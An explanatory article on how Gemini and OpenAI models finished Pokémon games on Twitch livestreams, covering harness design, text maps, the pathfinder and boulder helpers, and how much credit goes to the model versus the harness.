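# How Gemini and OpenAI models finished Pokémon games, and how much the harness did

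## The two streams, the games they finished and the question of credit

Gemini Plays Pokémon and GPT Plays Pokémon are livestreams on the video game streaming site Twitch in which a large language model plays Pokémon games. Joel Zhang, a software engineer, started the Gemini stream in March 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jonathan Verron, a freelance developer known as Clad3815, built the GPT stream and ran OpenAI's o3 on it, then GPT-5. Both streams followed the example of Claude Plays Pokémon, which David Hershey of Anthropic had started in February 2025 with the company's Claude model. By the end of the year, the Google and OpenAI models had finished several Pokémon games, while Claude had finished none.

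Each model played through a harness, a program that turned the game into text, offered tools, stored notes and pressed the buttons. The harnesses differed a good deal between streams, so when Gemini passed Claude in spring 2025, viewers disagreed about how much of the lead came from Google's model and how much from Zhang's harness.

### What finishing the game takes

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are two versions of one role-playing game, released for Nintendo's Game Boy in 1996. They are nearly identical, apart from a few creatures that appear in only one version. The player guides a boy through the region of Kanto, shown from above as a grid of square tiles. He catches and trains creatures, and fights other trainers with a team of up to six. Battles are turn-based, and nothing happens until the player picks a move.

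Eight towns have a gym, and the player earns a badge by beating each gym's leader. A player with all eight badges can battle the Elite Four, four strong trainers fought one after another, and then the Champion. Losing to any of the five means starting again with the first. Beating the Champion puts the player's team in the Hall of Fame, which counts as finishing Red or Blue.

Most of the difficulty lies between the gyms. The game doesn't list what to do next, so the player has to work it out from conversations with townspeople. Many routes stay blocked until one of the player's Pokémon knows the right move: Cut for a small tree, Surf for open water, Strength for a boulder. The player has to complete other errands to get the items that teach these moves. There are also mazes to get through. Mt. Moon is a cave with several floors between the first and second gyms. In the Rocket Hideout, a criminal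 gang's base, spinner tiles throw the player across the floor in a fixed direction. The Safari Zone, which holds the item for Surf, ends the visit after a set number of steps. Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four, has boulders that the player must push onto switches, much as in the puzzle game Sokoban.

A small mistake can waste hours. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Julian Bradshaw, 2025) describes a Safari Zone trip that Gemini wasted because its bag was full and it could not accept the item it had come for. Mistakes matter even more at the end of the game. In its faster run through Blue, Gemini needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion.

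People find this fairly easy. A good human speedrun of Red takes 1 hour 44 minutes, according to TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI*. Even Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which thousands of viewers typed commands at the same time and often worked against each other, finished Red in a little over 16 days.

### Why a language model needs a harness

"Model" here means the trained language model itself, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. It reads text and images and writes text, but it cannot press buttons. It can draw only on its training and its context, which is the text and images sent with each request. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while it plays, so anything it works out is lost unless a later request includes it.

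In 2025 the models also saw the game badly. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, put this difficulty first when discussing the streams in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, saying that a language model must first make out what the pixels mean. The April 2025 research notes *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red* include the heading "Model Vision of Pokémon Red is Bad. Really Bad." Their author estimated that getting Claude through Mt. Moon might take 50,000 steps and about $1,500. Bradshaw reported that, without a refined harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to get out of the bedroom where the game begins.

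The harness is all the software around the model that makes up for these gaps. Many people call it a scaffold. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, divide it into four parts:

- the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions;
- sub-agents, which are separate modules for special jobs such as battle strategy or puzzles;
- skills, which are reusable routines, from a plain button press up to a program that searches for a path;
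- memory, a store of facts and plans that lasts through the run.

The line between model and harness is a little blurred on the Gemini stream because some of the helpers were themselves Gemini. The pathfinder that planned routes was a second instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own instructions, most of which Gemini had written, according to Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It makes sense to credit the model with the reasoning that produces a route, and the harness with the decision to include a pathfinder and give it a labelled map to reason over.

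Newer models have needed less help than those of 2025, which relied on heavy harnesses. qingze, in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 completed a Pokémon game from screenshots alone, without maps or extra game data. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* listed Pokémon FireRed among the games GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten.

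### One turn of the loop

On his stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang described how the stream worked. The game runs in mGBA, an emulator that imitates the Game Boy on an ordinary computer. The harness connects to the emulator and can take screenshots, read data from the game's memory (RAM), and send button presses.

Suppose the player's character stands a few tiles from the door of a gym. The harness captures the screen and reads his position, the Pokémon in his party and the contents of the surrounding map from RAM. It lays a grid over the screenshot to help the model with positions. It then sends Gemini the screenshot, the data, a text map of the area explored so far and a record of recent turns. Gemini reasons about the situation and writes a reply, which may name a button, such as Up, or pass the problem to a specialist such as the pathfinder. When it names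 a button, the harness extracts it from the text, presses it in the emulator, waits for the game to update and captures the next screen.

This loop repeats tens of thousands of times. Roughly every 100 actions, a summary replaces the messages so that the record doesn't keep growing. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini, which Zhang named Guidance Gemini, critiques the recent play.

Verron's stream ran on the same principle. GPT-5 worked from screenshots, a list of goals and a minimap, according to Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week*. Viewers of the earlier o3 run could watch the model save notes to a memory.

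Gemini took about half a minute over each decision, and it could get through the game only because the game waits for the player in most places. Cycling Road is an exception, because its slope pushes the player south whenever nothing is in the way. A human pressing buttons at normal speed would not notice a problem there, but the harness leaves a short delay between presses. Google describes how the slope and the delay together turned two tiles, each open only to the north, into a trap that Gemini had to invent a way to escape.

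### Who ran the streams, and with whose help

Zhang, who had no affiliation with Google, started on 28 March 2025 with an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At first he wanted to build the harness in front of a live audience, and he changed it whenever the model had trouble. Gemini finished Blue on 2 May, after 813 hours. He started a new run on 17 May and restarted it on 22 May, when Hershey's stream switched to Claude 4, so that viewers could watch the two side by side. This time he left the harness unchanged, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours.

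It is not entirely clear who paid for the first run. Bradshaw thought it likely that Zhang had spent a substantial amount of his own money, and repeated viewers' speculation that Google had been in touch and might have helped with credits. Google soon showed its interest publicly. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, praised a Gemini win on stage at the company's annual conference, and the Gemini 2.5 technical report has a section on the stream and includes thanks to Zhang for sharing his design. The 2026 paper that Zhang wrote with Seth Karten and others has a co-author at Google DeepMind and acknowledges the laboratory's support.

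OpenAI's part was similar. In a thread about the o3 run titled *Livestream* on OpenAI's developer forum, one user offered to work on the harness for free and learned that OpenAI had not put the stream together. OpenAI employees did have the stream running on an office television for a time, according to Isabelle Bousquette's Wall Street Journal report, which Mint carried in January 2026. The report adds that both independent developers later received some support from the laboratories. By late 2025, each developer had free use of only one company's models.

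### The completions

The table gives the finished games, with each length in whatever units the stream or the press reported.

| Model | Game | Finished | Length | Harness during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 2 May 2025 | 813 hours, about 106,500 actions | Zhang changed it as the run went on |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | June 2025 | 406.5 hours, 36,801 actions | Fixed |
| o3 | Red | 2025, before GPT-5 | 18,184 steps | Not stated |
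| GPT-5 | Red | August 2025 | 6,470 steps, just under a week | Not stated |
| Gemini | Yellow Legacy, hard mode | August 2025 | More than 160,000 turns | Not fixed: the model wrote and revised its own tools |
| GPT-5 | Crystal | 2025 | 9,517 steps, 202 hours | Not stated |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | November 2025 | About 424.5 hours, 1.88 billion tokens | Not fixed: the model wrote and revised its own tools |
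| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Late 2025 | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | Not stated |

Yellow Legacy is a fan-made modification of Pokémon Yellow, a later edition of the same game, and its hard mode is difficult. Gemini reached the Champion four times and won on the fourth. Karten and colleagues date that win to August 2025. They also describe the agent being stuck near an early town for three and a half hours on 29 August in their appendix, so either the win came in the last days of the month, the run continued after the win, or the date is approximate.

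Crystal, released in 2000, is a longer game. After the player beats its league, it opens up Kanto, the region from the earlier game, and ends with a fight against Red, that game's hero. Gemini's run reached that fight.

Several outlets reported the Red step counts for o3 and GPT-5, including TechRadar in *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. The evidence for GPT-5 on Crystal is weaker, because the figures of 9,517 steps and 202 hours come from a news round-up on the blogging site Steemit, *GPT-5 Conquers Pokémon Crystal & Google Translate Gets Gemini-Powered Upgrade*. But GPT-5.1 needed almost the same number of steps a few months later, which makes the count believable. It is less certain whether o3 also finished Crystal. According to the round-up, GPT-5 was three times as efficient as its predecessors. This might be a comparison with an o3 run on Crystal, but it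 might equally refer to Red, where GPT-5 took a little over a third of o3's steps. The table therefore leaves out o3 on Crystal.

### Hours, steps and tokens

It is tempting to read down the "Length" column and rank the models. The units do not allow it.

The number of hours a run takes depends on how long the model spends thinking, how fast its servers are, what pauses the harness builds in, and whether the service goes down. Google chose hours for its charts because they allow for models that act at different speeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, takes less time over each action but needs more actions. That is a fair reason when the runs share a harness and a working service. But the hours Gemini 3 Pro took on Crystal partly reflect demand for Google's servers that month rather than skill at Pokémon. It spent long spells waiting because the model was "often overloaded", according to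 Zhang's write-up, which a reader quoted in alphabetting's discussion thread, *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*.

Steps (or turns, or actions) count the model's decisions, regardless of how long each one takes or how much it involves. Some harnesses accept one button press at a time, while others let the model send a list of buttons or give a destination to a tool that walks there. A model can cross a town in one step under one harness and need thirty under another. GPT-5's week on Red averaged roughly a minute and a half per step, and Gemini's June run on Blue averaged 40 seconds per action. GPT-5's steps took longer because of more thinking, more button presses or slower servers, but the totals can't distinguish between these. Gemini's 36,801 steps and GPT-5's 6,470 therefore don't show that GPT-5 played nearly six times as well, even though the two games are almost the same.

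The word itself has caused confusion. TechRadar took the 6,470 steps for paces that the character walked. The Steemit post has "moves".

Even within one stream, the size of the improvement depends on the unit. Gemini's June run on Blue took half as many hours as the run that ended in May, but only about a third as many actions, because each action took longer. GPT-5.1 nearly halved GPT-5's hours on Crystal but used almost as many steps, so someone could support or dispute a claim of rapid progress by choosing which figure to quote.

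In the *Livestream* thread, a user announced that other models had taken more than twice as long as o3 to win the first badge, but the table posted as proof mixed units. It listed 710 steps and about 12 hours for o3, 5,000 steps for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no hours given, and about 35 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no steps given. So o3 beat Claude on steps and Gemini on hours, but the table gives no way to compare Claude with Gemini. The counters could be wrong, too. On Zhang's stream, neither the timer nor the action counter ran for about the first 48 hours. He later corrected the timer, but as of April 2025 he had not corrected the action count because nobody knew how many actions were missing.

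In their 2026 experiments, Karten and colleagues use a stricter unit, the single button press. If the model sends A, A and Down together, that counts as three. This allows a fair comparison between harnesses that accept lists of buttons and those that do not. A press still counts the same whether the model thought for one second or ten minutes before making it.

Tokens, the fragments of words a model reads and writes, are the closest measure of computing cost. Here too a total can mislead, because most of the tokens in these runs are input that the harness sends repeatedly, and input is cheaper than output. A user in the o3 thread estimated that an average step used 20,000 tokens of new input, 40,000 of stored input at a reduced price, and 1,500 of output. At the prices he assumed, 3,000 steps cost $1,080, or 36 cents each. At that rate, all 18,184 steps would cost about $6,500. A reader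 of Zhang's Crystal write-up multiplied 1.88 billion tokens by the output price and got $22,560, which would be right only if Gemini had written every token.

### The model, or the framework

The argument about credit began before any model had finished a game. In April 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, who led the product team for Google's AI Studio, announced Gemini's progress and remarked that the "next best model only has 3 so far, though with a different agent harness". He was referring to Claude, which had three badges. When Bradshaw compared the streams that month, Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game after about 68,000 actions as Claude was after about 215,000.

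Google's answer came in its technical report, where a chart headed "The model matters" compares different Gemini models in the same harness. Google wrote that changing the model "had a strong effect on performance", but this claim covers only Gemini models and has no bearing on Claude. Google also acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to use the raw pixels of the screen, and that the harness therefore had to supply the necessary information as text.

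Zhang was more modest about the model than Google was. When a Reddit user asked him why Gemini had done so much better at Pokémon than Claude, he replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." His *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page asked readers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and received different information. He thought Claude's framework had many shortcomings, and wanted to see how far Gemini would get with the right tools. His reply comes close to an admission against interest, but it is still an opinion, as he had not tried Claude in his own harness when he gave it.

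Bradshaw also worried more broadly that if models get too much scaffolding, "we're hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses". The danger is real, because a program can finish Pokémon without a language model. In February 2025, a small neural network beat Red after training on that game alone, with rewards that its makers had tuned to particular places in it. A scripted bot had beaten the game in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017. A developer who kept adding tools would eventually have a program that could finish the game with almost any language model, or with none. Hershey thought it would be "trivial" to build a better Pokémon program that used Claude, and had deliberately not done so. Bradshaw doubted that it would be trivial, but he wanted models to manage mostly on their own before he would treat the game as a measure of their ability.

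One of his readers objected that nobody had called the streams a rigorous test, and asked why getting so far with fairly light scaffolding was not a win for the model. The objection has some merit, because Gemini, not the 2025 harness, chose the goals and picked the moves in battle. Businesses don't use bare models either. Hershey told the Journal that he often passes on to Anthropic's customers what he has learned from building his Pokémon harness. Testing a model and its harness together is the right way to judge a product, but not the model itself. The Journal's article, as carried by Mint, concluded that the GPT and Gemini wins might be due more to the harnesses than to the models.

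These positions conflict less than they seem to, and a little notation makes it plain. Write P(model, harness) for how far a model gets in a given harness with a given amount of play. What viewers saw in April was the gap between P(Gemini, Zhang) and P(Claude, Hershey). It splits into two parts:

P(Gemini, Zhang) − P(Claude, Hershey) = [P(Gemini, Zhang) − P(Claude, Zhang)] + [P(Claude, Zhang) − P(Claude, Hershey)]

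Only the model changes in the bracket where both terms use Zhang's harness, so that bracket gives the model's share. The bracket where both terms use Claude gives the harness's share. Zhang's reply to the Reddit user was effectively a guess that the harness's share was larger. Google's chart measures something similar to the model's share, but with a smaller Gemini in place of Claude, and these claims could all be true.

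This split of the credit depends on P(Claude, Zhang), the run in which Claude plays with Zhang's tools. One could also split the gap using P(Gemini, Hershey), and the shares would differ if, for example, Gemini made better use of a text map than Claude did. In that case the harness has no single share of the credit, because its value depends on the model using it.

Nobody could fill the gap quickly in 2025, because a single attempt took weeks and the results depended heavily on luck. Claude's time in Mt. Moon, for example, varied wildly from one attempt to the next. Bradshaw thought a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models to test. In June 2025, the last item on Zhang's list of tentative plans was a run with a different model for comparison, "e.g. Claude or o3".

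## How the game screen was turned into text

The first job of Zhang's harness was to describe in text what Gemini could not reliably get from the picture. According to Google, the first run was partly meant to find out how little of this text a model needs to finish the game. The amount grew over time, and by June 2025 Zhang had marked "give Gemini more information about the game state" as done on a list of planned improvements.

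### What Gemini received each turn

The Game Boy's screen is 160 pixels wide and 144 high. While the character is walking around, the screen shows 10 squares across and 9 down, so most of a town is out of view. Besides the grid, Zhang's program printed data on each screenshot. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) reconstructs the agent's input from Google's description to demonstrate a notation the authors designed. In that reconstruction, the screenshot includes hit points (how much more damage a Pokémon can take), the character's coordinates and ID codes for items.

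Zhang ran Pokémon Blue with a fan-made patch that redraws its graphics in the style of the next generation of Pokémon games. He mentioned the patch on his page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, to explain why the game looked different, but did not say whether it made the screen easier for Gemini to read.

The rest came from the emulator's memory. A game stores numbers, including the character's column and row, the hit points of each Pokémon in the party and a code for the type of tile on each square, and draws the screen from them. A program given the memory address of each number can read it, look up what it stands for and write "water" without image recognition. Zhang's harness got the tile types, the character's position and information about the party this way. According to Google, the tile labels included water, ground, grass, spinner and "cuttable", for small trees. The harness also marked warps,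 the points such as doors and stairs that take the player to a different map. Gemini received these labels in the explored-area map, a text record of the squares it had already seen.

The example input below contains the kinds of facts these descriptions mention, but its layout, wording and numbers are invented.

```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY
Place: Vermilion City
Position: column 15, row 17
Party: Wartortle, level 24, HP 61/70
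       Bellsprout, level 18, HP 40/45, knows Cut
Items: Potion x3, Poké Ball x5
Tiles nearby:
  column 14, row 17: ground, visited 2 times
  column 16, row 17: water
  column 15, row 18: cuttable
  column 15, row 19: ground, not visited
  column 12, row 19: exit to another map
```

Gemini's system prompt explained how to read the real translation. To read this one, you only need to know that row numbers increase towards the bottom of the screen. The square directly below the character therefore holds a tree that Cut removes, and Bellsprout knows Cut. An exit that might be the gym is beyond the tree, three columns to the left. Gemini could plan to face down, use Cut and walk through the gap without recognising the tree or the door in the picture.

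### Why the picture was not enough

Gemini 2.5 Pro took only an occasional cue from the Game Boy's pixels, although it did well on other visual tasks. It scored 82% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. In one demonstration, Google asked it about a T-shirt in a one-second scene from a 46-minute video. It got the colour right in all three attempts, and the time of the scene to within three seconds.

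Google does not explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that moving around in Pokémon requires locating things more precisely than describing a photograph does. "There is a door near the top of the building" is a good caption, but a player who is one column off walks into the wall. Each square is also only 16 pixels on a side, and a few pixels distinguish a ledge the character can jump down from a fence he can't cross.

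In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw guessed that vision might be the main obstacle for both models, and that they would do "much, much better" if they fully understood the images. Claude's harness also supplied facts from the game's memory, along with marked-up screenshots, but Gemini's text labels were more detailed, which Bradshaw considered a significant advantage.

The practice was also common outside these streams. qingze studied nine open-source harnesses for playing Pokémon and concluded that "vision-only" was mostly a marketing term. Some makers said their model saw only the screen, as a human would, but their harnesses copied coordinates and a map number from the game's memory every turn. One of these harnesses never sent the screenshot to the model.

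Misreading the screen can't have been the whole problem, though. *Research Notes* reports that in the April 2025 tests of Claude, Gemini and o3 on Red, models navigated badly even when the screenshot was replaced with a map of open and blocked squares taken from the game's memory. Google saw something similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often failed to find fairly simple paths in Zhang's harness.

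### Playing without images

Zhang tested how much the images contributed by removing all of them from Gemini's context during one part of the game, so that it had to play from text alone. Removing a component to see how much depends on it is called an ablation.

Gemini played about as well without the images, and Google took this to suggest that most of its performance did not depend much on them. Google's wording is slightly garbled, saying that the model functioned "roughly as well as without the vision information", but the meaning is clear enough.

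So the model was relying mainly on the text, at least in that part of the game. The ablation also suggests that the grid overlay was helping very little by then, because removing the screenshots removed the grid drawn on them. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, however, names grid overlays among the support tools without which the system "wouldn't work nearly as well". The text probably also included dialogue and menus. Neither Zhang nor Google lists them among the extracted data, but a model with no images could hardly follow a conversation or choose an item without them.

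*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, a June 2025 commentary on Google's report, put the finding more strongly: "Gemini didn't need to see the screen." It draws a fair lesson about how the choice of information affects an agent, but the evidence for such a general statement is thin. Google does not report where in the game the test took place, how long it lasted or how anyone measured "roughly as well", and it mentions no repeat. Progress in Pokémon depends so much on luck that one informal trial could easily fail to show a loss of, say, a tenth of the model's speed. The result might also have differed in another part of the game, particularly one with an object the harness did not label.

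Even a longer test of the same kind would be limited, because Zhang compared text plus images with text alone and did not test images alone. When two sources carry much the same information, removing one can make little difference even if the model could have managed with either. The ablation therefore shows only that the images added little to this text. Other evidence suggests that Gemini could not have played from the images alone, mainly Google's remarks about the pixels and the trouble that models had leaving the first bedroom without a refined harness.

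The result also doesn't necessarily carry over to other models. A model that was better at reading images might have used the screenshots to catch mistakes in its plans, and so played worse without them.

### What o3 and GPT-5 received

Much less is public about the inputs on Verron's stream. The first post in the *Livestream* thread invited people to see how o3 "analyzes the map visually", and press coverage of GPT-5 mentioned screenshots and a minimap, so both models evidently received images.

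Forum users tried to infer the rest from what appeared on the stream. One suspected that o3's input included "some backend of the game". Another complained that the harness was sending a raw dump of data to a single model call, and took it as obvious that the harness already tracked health, skills and levels. The estimate of 20,000 tokens of new input per step also suggests that the harness sent game data as text, because one small screenshot would normally use only a small part of that. But the remainder could have been notes, goals or the minimap, and none of these users had seen the prompt.

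The basic facts about the Red runs are still undocumented:

- which data, if any, Verron's program read from game memory;
- whether it labelled tiles and exits in text, as Zhang's did;
- whether the screenshots had a grid;
- whether GPT-5 received the same inputs as o3.

Verron later published code, but Clad3815's *gpt-play-pokemon-firered* (2026) is a harness for FireRed, a remake of Red with new graphics and a different memory layout, so it can't show what he gave o3 and GPT-5 in 2025. This limits any comparison with Gemini, because a fuller or better-organised description of the screen could explain some of GPT-5's lower step count.

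### Facts a player could see, and facts a player could not

The natural defence of reading game memory is that it only makes up for the model's poor vision. The model can't recognise a lake at a glance as a person can, so the program labels it "water". If that were all the harness did, most of the credit for the play would still belong to the model.

One way to test the defence is to check which of the facts a human player could get from the screen.

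| Fact | Can a player see it? |
|---|---|
| Hit points of the player's Pokémon in battle | Yes, at a glance |
| Levels and moves of the party, items in the bag | Yes, after opening a menu |
| Water, grass, small trees, spinner tiles | Yes, but the player must learn what the drawings mean |
| Doors, stairs and other exits | Usually |
| Exact column and row | No |
| The game's internal number for the current map | No, though signs give the names of towns |
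| How many times the character has visited a square | No, the player has to remember |

The defence works well for the upper rows. Zhang also kept squares hidden until Gemini had explored them, so, like a human player, it could not see the layout of a cave before entering it. The published descriptions of the harness do not mention giving Gemini secrets such as the positions of hidden items.

For some tiles, the harness partly interpreted the screen as well as describing it. A new player sees an odd little tree in the road and has to learn, from a townsperson or by experimenting, that a move called Cut will remove it. The label "cuttable" identified both the tree and the way to remove it. The harness also labeled some floor tiles "spinner", though a new player would understand them only after stepping on one.

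A human who wants to check the party's health between battles has to press several buttons to go through the menus. If the harness prints the same numbers in every input, the model can read them without pressing any. Over a whole playthrough that could save many actions, which is another reason to be careful when comparing step counts from different harnesses.

Coordinates are the hardest case because players never see "column 15, row 17" on the screen, yet models use coordinates mostly as a replacement for sight. A player can see that a door is up and to the left, or that the character didn't move when he bumped into a fence. A model can work out both by subtracting coordinates. Coordinates also add precision, because positions read from the game's memory avoid the one-square errors that people sometimes make when glancing at the screen.

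OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later beat FireRed on Verron's stream with a vision-only harness. This gives the defence some support, since it shows that a model that sees well enough can do without this kind of help, at least in that game.

When testing a model, whether a fact is visible in the game may matter less than whether supplying it removes the difficulty being tested. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) describe a competition they organised on Pokémon Emerald, a later game. Agents got the screen, plus the species, levels, health and status of their party. The organisers withheld items, moves, moving obstacles and the state of puzzles so that perception would remain hard. Players can find both moves and levels in the same menus, so visibility alone did not determine what was withheld. They wrote that some of the success of the 2025 playthroughs might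 have come from "hardcoded assumptions that simplified perception".

A second model that described each screenshot in a table would have been a closer substitute for eyesight. A user in the o3 thread proposed something like this. The second model could pass on only what the screen showed, and if it mistook a ledge for a fence, the model playing the game would receive that error.

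## Maps, pathfinding and puzzle helpers

Many areas a Pokémon player must cross are several screens wide, so a model that knows exactly what is on the screen can still wander for hours because the exit is off screen. Besides the map of explored areas, Zhang's harness gave Gemini two helpers that could use the map to plan, one for routes and one for boulder puzzles.

### The explored-area map

Once Gemini had explored a square, the harness automatically added it to the map with its tile and exit labels, and counted the character's visits to it. Google calls this a fog-of-war map. Viewers saw the map as a small picture above the game, but Gemini received only a text version in XML, which puts each item between labelled tags.

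A map stored as text takes up many tokens. At a guessed 30 tokens per square, a cave floor of 40 by 36 squares would take about 43,000. That would help explain why the route helper often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens.

The system prompt told Gemini to explore, an instruction Google singles out as crucial. A player with the map and this instruction can repeatedly walk to a place where known squares border unknown ones and look at what appears. In a cave, this eventually reveals every square the character can walk to, usually including the exit, even if the player understands nothing about the cave. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a set of notes from December 2025, describes the same combination. Good prompting makes the model explore nearly everything first, so it always has a map it can understand, which gets around many of its weaknesses in vision and spatial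 reasoning.

*PokeRL* (2026) ran a small controlled test of whether a record of visited squares helps, though not with a language model. It trained two versions of a small neural network on Pokémon Red. One received only the greyscale picture, and the other also received a record of the squares it had visited on the current map. After 300,000 steps each, the network with the record visited 48.1 different squares per episode, compared with 34.2 for the other, and took 3.1 steps per square instead of 4.8. It covered 41% of Pallet Town, where the game begins, instead of 12%. That is a much bigger difference than the one in squares visited, so the two measures probably don't cover the same stretch of play. Some improvement makes sense, though, because a network that sees only the current picture can't tell a new corridor from one it has just left.

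The map was less useful in areas Gemini had fully explored. After Gemini won its first run in May 2025, the stream continued, and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon, which it had already crossed once. One viewer suggested that the earlier visit was now hampering it, because the map had no unexplored areas to guide it in the right direction. This is only a guess, but it fits how the map worked. On a complete map, Gemini had to pick the right exit and plan a route to it, and an instruction to explore doesn't help with that.

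### Finding a route on a known map

Programs have long been able to find the shortest route over known squares. The simplest method is breadth-first search. Suppose the player stands at S and wants to reach G, where dots are open ground and # is wall.

```
column    1 2 3 4 5

row 1     . . . . .
row 2     . # S # .
row 3     # # # # .
row 4     . . G . .
```

G is only two squares below S, but there is a wall in between. The search works outwards from S. It lists every square the player can reach in one move, then every new square he can reach in two, and so on:

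- 1 move: column 3, row 1, because the player can only go up
- 2 moves: columns 2 and 4 in row 1
- 3 moves: columns 1 and 5 in row 1
- 4 moves: columns 1 and 5 in row 2
- 5 moves: column 5, row 3, because the left-hand branch has come to a dead end
- 6 moves: column 5, row 4
- 7 moves: column 4, row 4
- 8 moves: column 3, row 4, which is G

With these numbers written in, the grid looks like this:

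```
column    1 2 3 4 5

row 1     3 2 1 2 3
row 2     4 # S # 4
row 3     # # # # 5
row 4     . . 8 7 6
```

The program gets the route by stepping back from G through 7, 6, 5 and so on to S. From S to G, the moves are up, right, right, down, down, down, left, left. There is no shorter route, because the search would have found it earlier.

A player might try to get as close to G as he can on every move. Ignoring walls, he starts two squares away. He can only go up, which puts him three away. From there, going left or right would put him four away, while going back down would put him two away, so he goes back down and repeats these two moves forever. The correct route takes him as far as five squares from G before it turns back, and he isn't closer than when he started until the seventh move.

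A visit counter can break this loop. A player who prefers the neighbouring square he has visited least will turn left or right in row 1 instead of going back to S.

### Topological traps

Gemini repeatedly had trouble with what Google calls topological traps. The objective looks close and easy to reach, so it acts as an "attractor", but the real solution requires a detour. On floor B3F of the Rocket Hideout, an item and the correct staircase are to the south, and the player can reach them only by going the long way around. The only way through the Route 13 maze is a narrow pass at the top. On the third floor of Victory Road, the player has to push a boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left, while ignoring the boulders, ladders and exits to the south.

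Google defines the trap by the reasoning a puzzle requires rather than by the floor layout, so the Victory Road puzzle counts even though the boulder, not the player, has to take the long way.

Claude Opus 4.5, which played without an explored-area map, got stuck in a similar spot in late 2025. It knew its goal in the Rocket Hideout was to the right, but the only way forward was over two spinner tiles on its left. It visited the spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the spinners on fewer than five of those visits. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that Claude spent about 9,000 reasoning steps on the problem, and attributes the failure to Claude paying less attention to the picture when it was close to its goal. Poor vision and closeness to the goal may both have contributed, and their effects are hard to separate.

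Gemini could solve these puzzles if it had to work out the whole solution at once and the context was not too long. Google doesn't explain why, but the grid suggests a reason. A player who chooses one move at a time is tempted on every turn to head straight for the goal, so the first moves of the detour look like mistakes. If he plans all eight moves together, he can see that they lead to G.

### The pathfinder

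Gemini's pathfinder planned whole routes in this way. After picking a destination, Gemini either worked out the moves itself or called the pathfinder, a second Gemini instance prompted to simulate a search algorithm mentally and check the resulting path against the map. No search program ran, so the model had to work through something like the list above in its own reasoning, for a much larger map, while keeping track of the squares it had already covered.

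Accounts differ on how much the prompt specified about the pathfinding algorithm. According to a chat command on the stream, quoted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, the pathfinder simulated breadth-first search. Google reports that the prompt left the algorithm open. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang gives breadth-first search as an example but says the model could choose any method.

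Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April 2025, and it helped Gemini get through the B3F maze. Google reports that the pathfinder could solve this maze in one attempt. The game data gave only the direction each spinner throws the player, so the model had to work out where he would land. A search can treat a step onto a spinner as a move to the landing square, but this adds a calculation at every spinner.

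The pathfinder found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases up to 150. Google also credits it with getting Gemini through the Route 13 maze and the Safari Zone, where the player has 500 steps to cross four maps. The Safari Zone is a weaker example of the pathfinder's value. Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and 5 in the second to get the items for both Surf and Strength. But Zhang had changed other parts of the harness between the runs, and luck matters too, so we can't tell from the improvement how much the pathfinder helped.

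A small difference in reliability per step can become a large one over a long route. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will complete a 50-step route without a mistake about 60% of the time, and a 150-step route about 22% of the time. At 97% per step, those figures fall to 22% and 1%. These rates are invented, and checking the path would catch some mistakes.

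This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash, which struggled even with simple paths, could not find routes as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google attributes the gap to Pro's better reasoning over long contexts, but gives no success rate for either model, so it isn't clear how often Pro's long routes failed.

The pathfinder also helped only when Gemini called it. When the party's health was low, Gemini repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal or escape, and it stopped using the pathfinder completely for stretches of play. Google calls this "agent panic", and it happened often enough for people in the Twitch chat to notice. *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red* reports that Claude rarely used a navigation tool even without a crisis. At first Claude "pretty much never used it", and later it used it only now and then.

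### The boulder helper

Boulders make the search harder because they move, so the search must track each boulder's position as well as the player's. On a floor with 100 open squares, a player alone has 100 possible positions. With one boulder there are 9,900 possible arrangements, and with two identical boulders there are 485,100. Many of these never come up in play, but a model can easily make mistakes tracking the rest without a tool.

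Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road on its own. It was making slow progress on the others when Zhang added the Boulder Puzzle Strategist, another instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The helper's prompt covered how boulders move, what the puzzle required, how to verify a path and how to write out the solution. The helper simulated sequences of pushes in its reasoning and solved some of the complex puzzles on the first try.

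Gemini had already solved half the puzzles, so the helper didn't give it an entirely new ability. Zhang says Gemini could occasionally succeed alone, and that the helper made it more reliable by focusing its reasoning on the puzzle.

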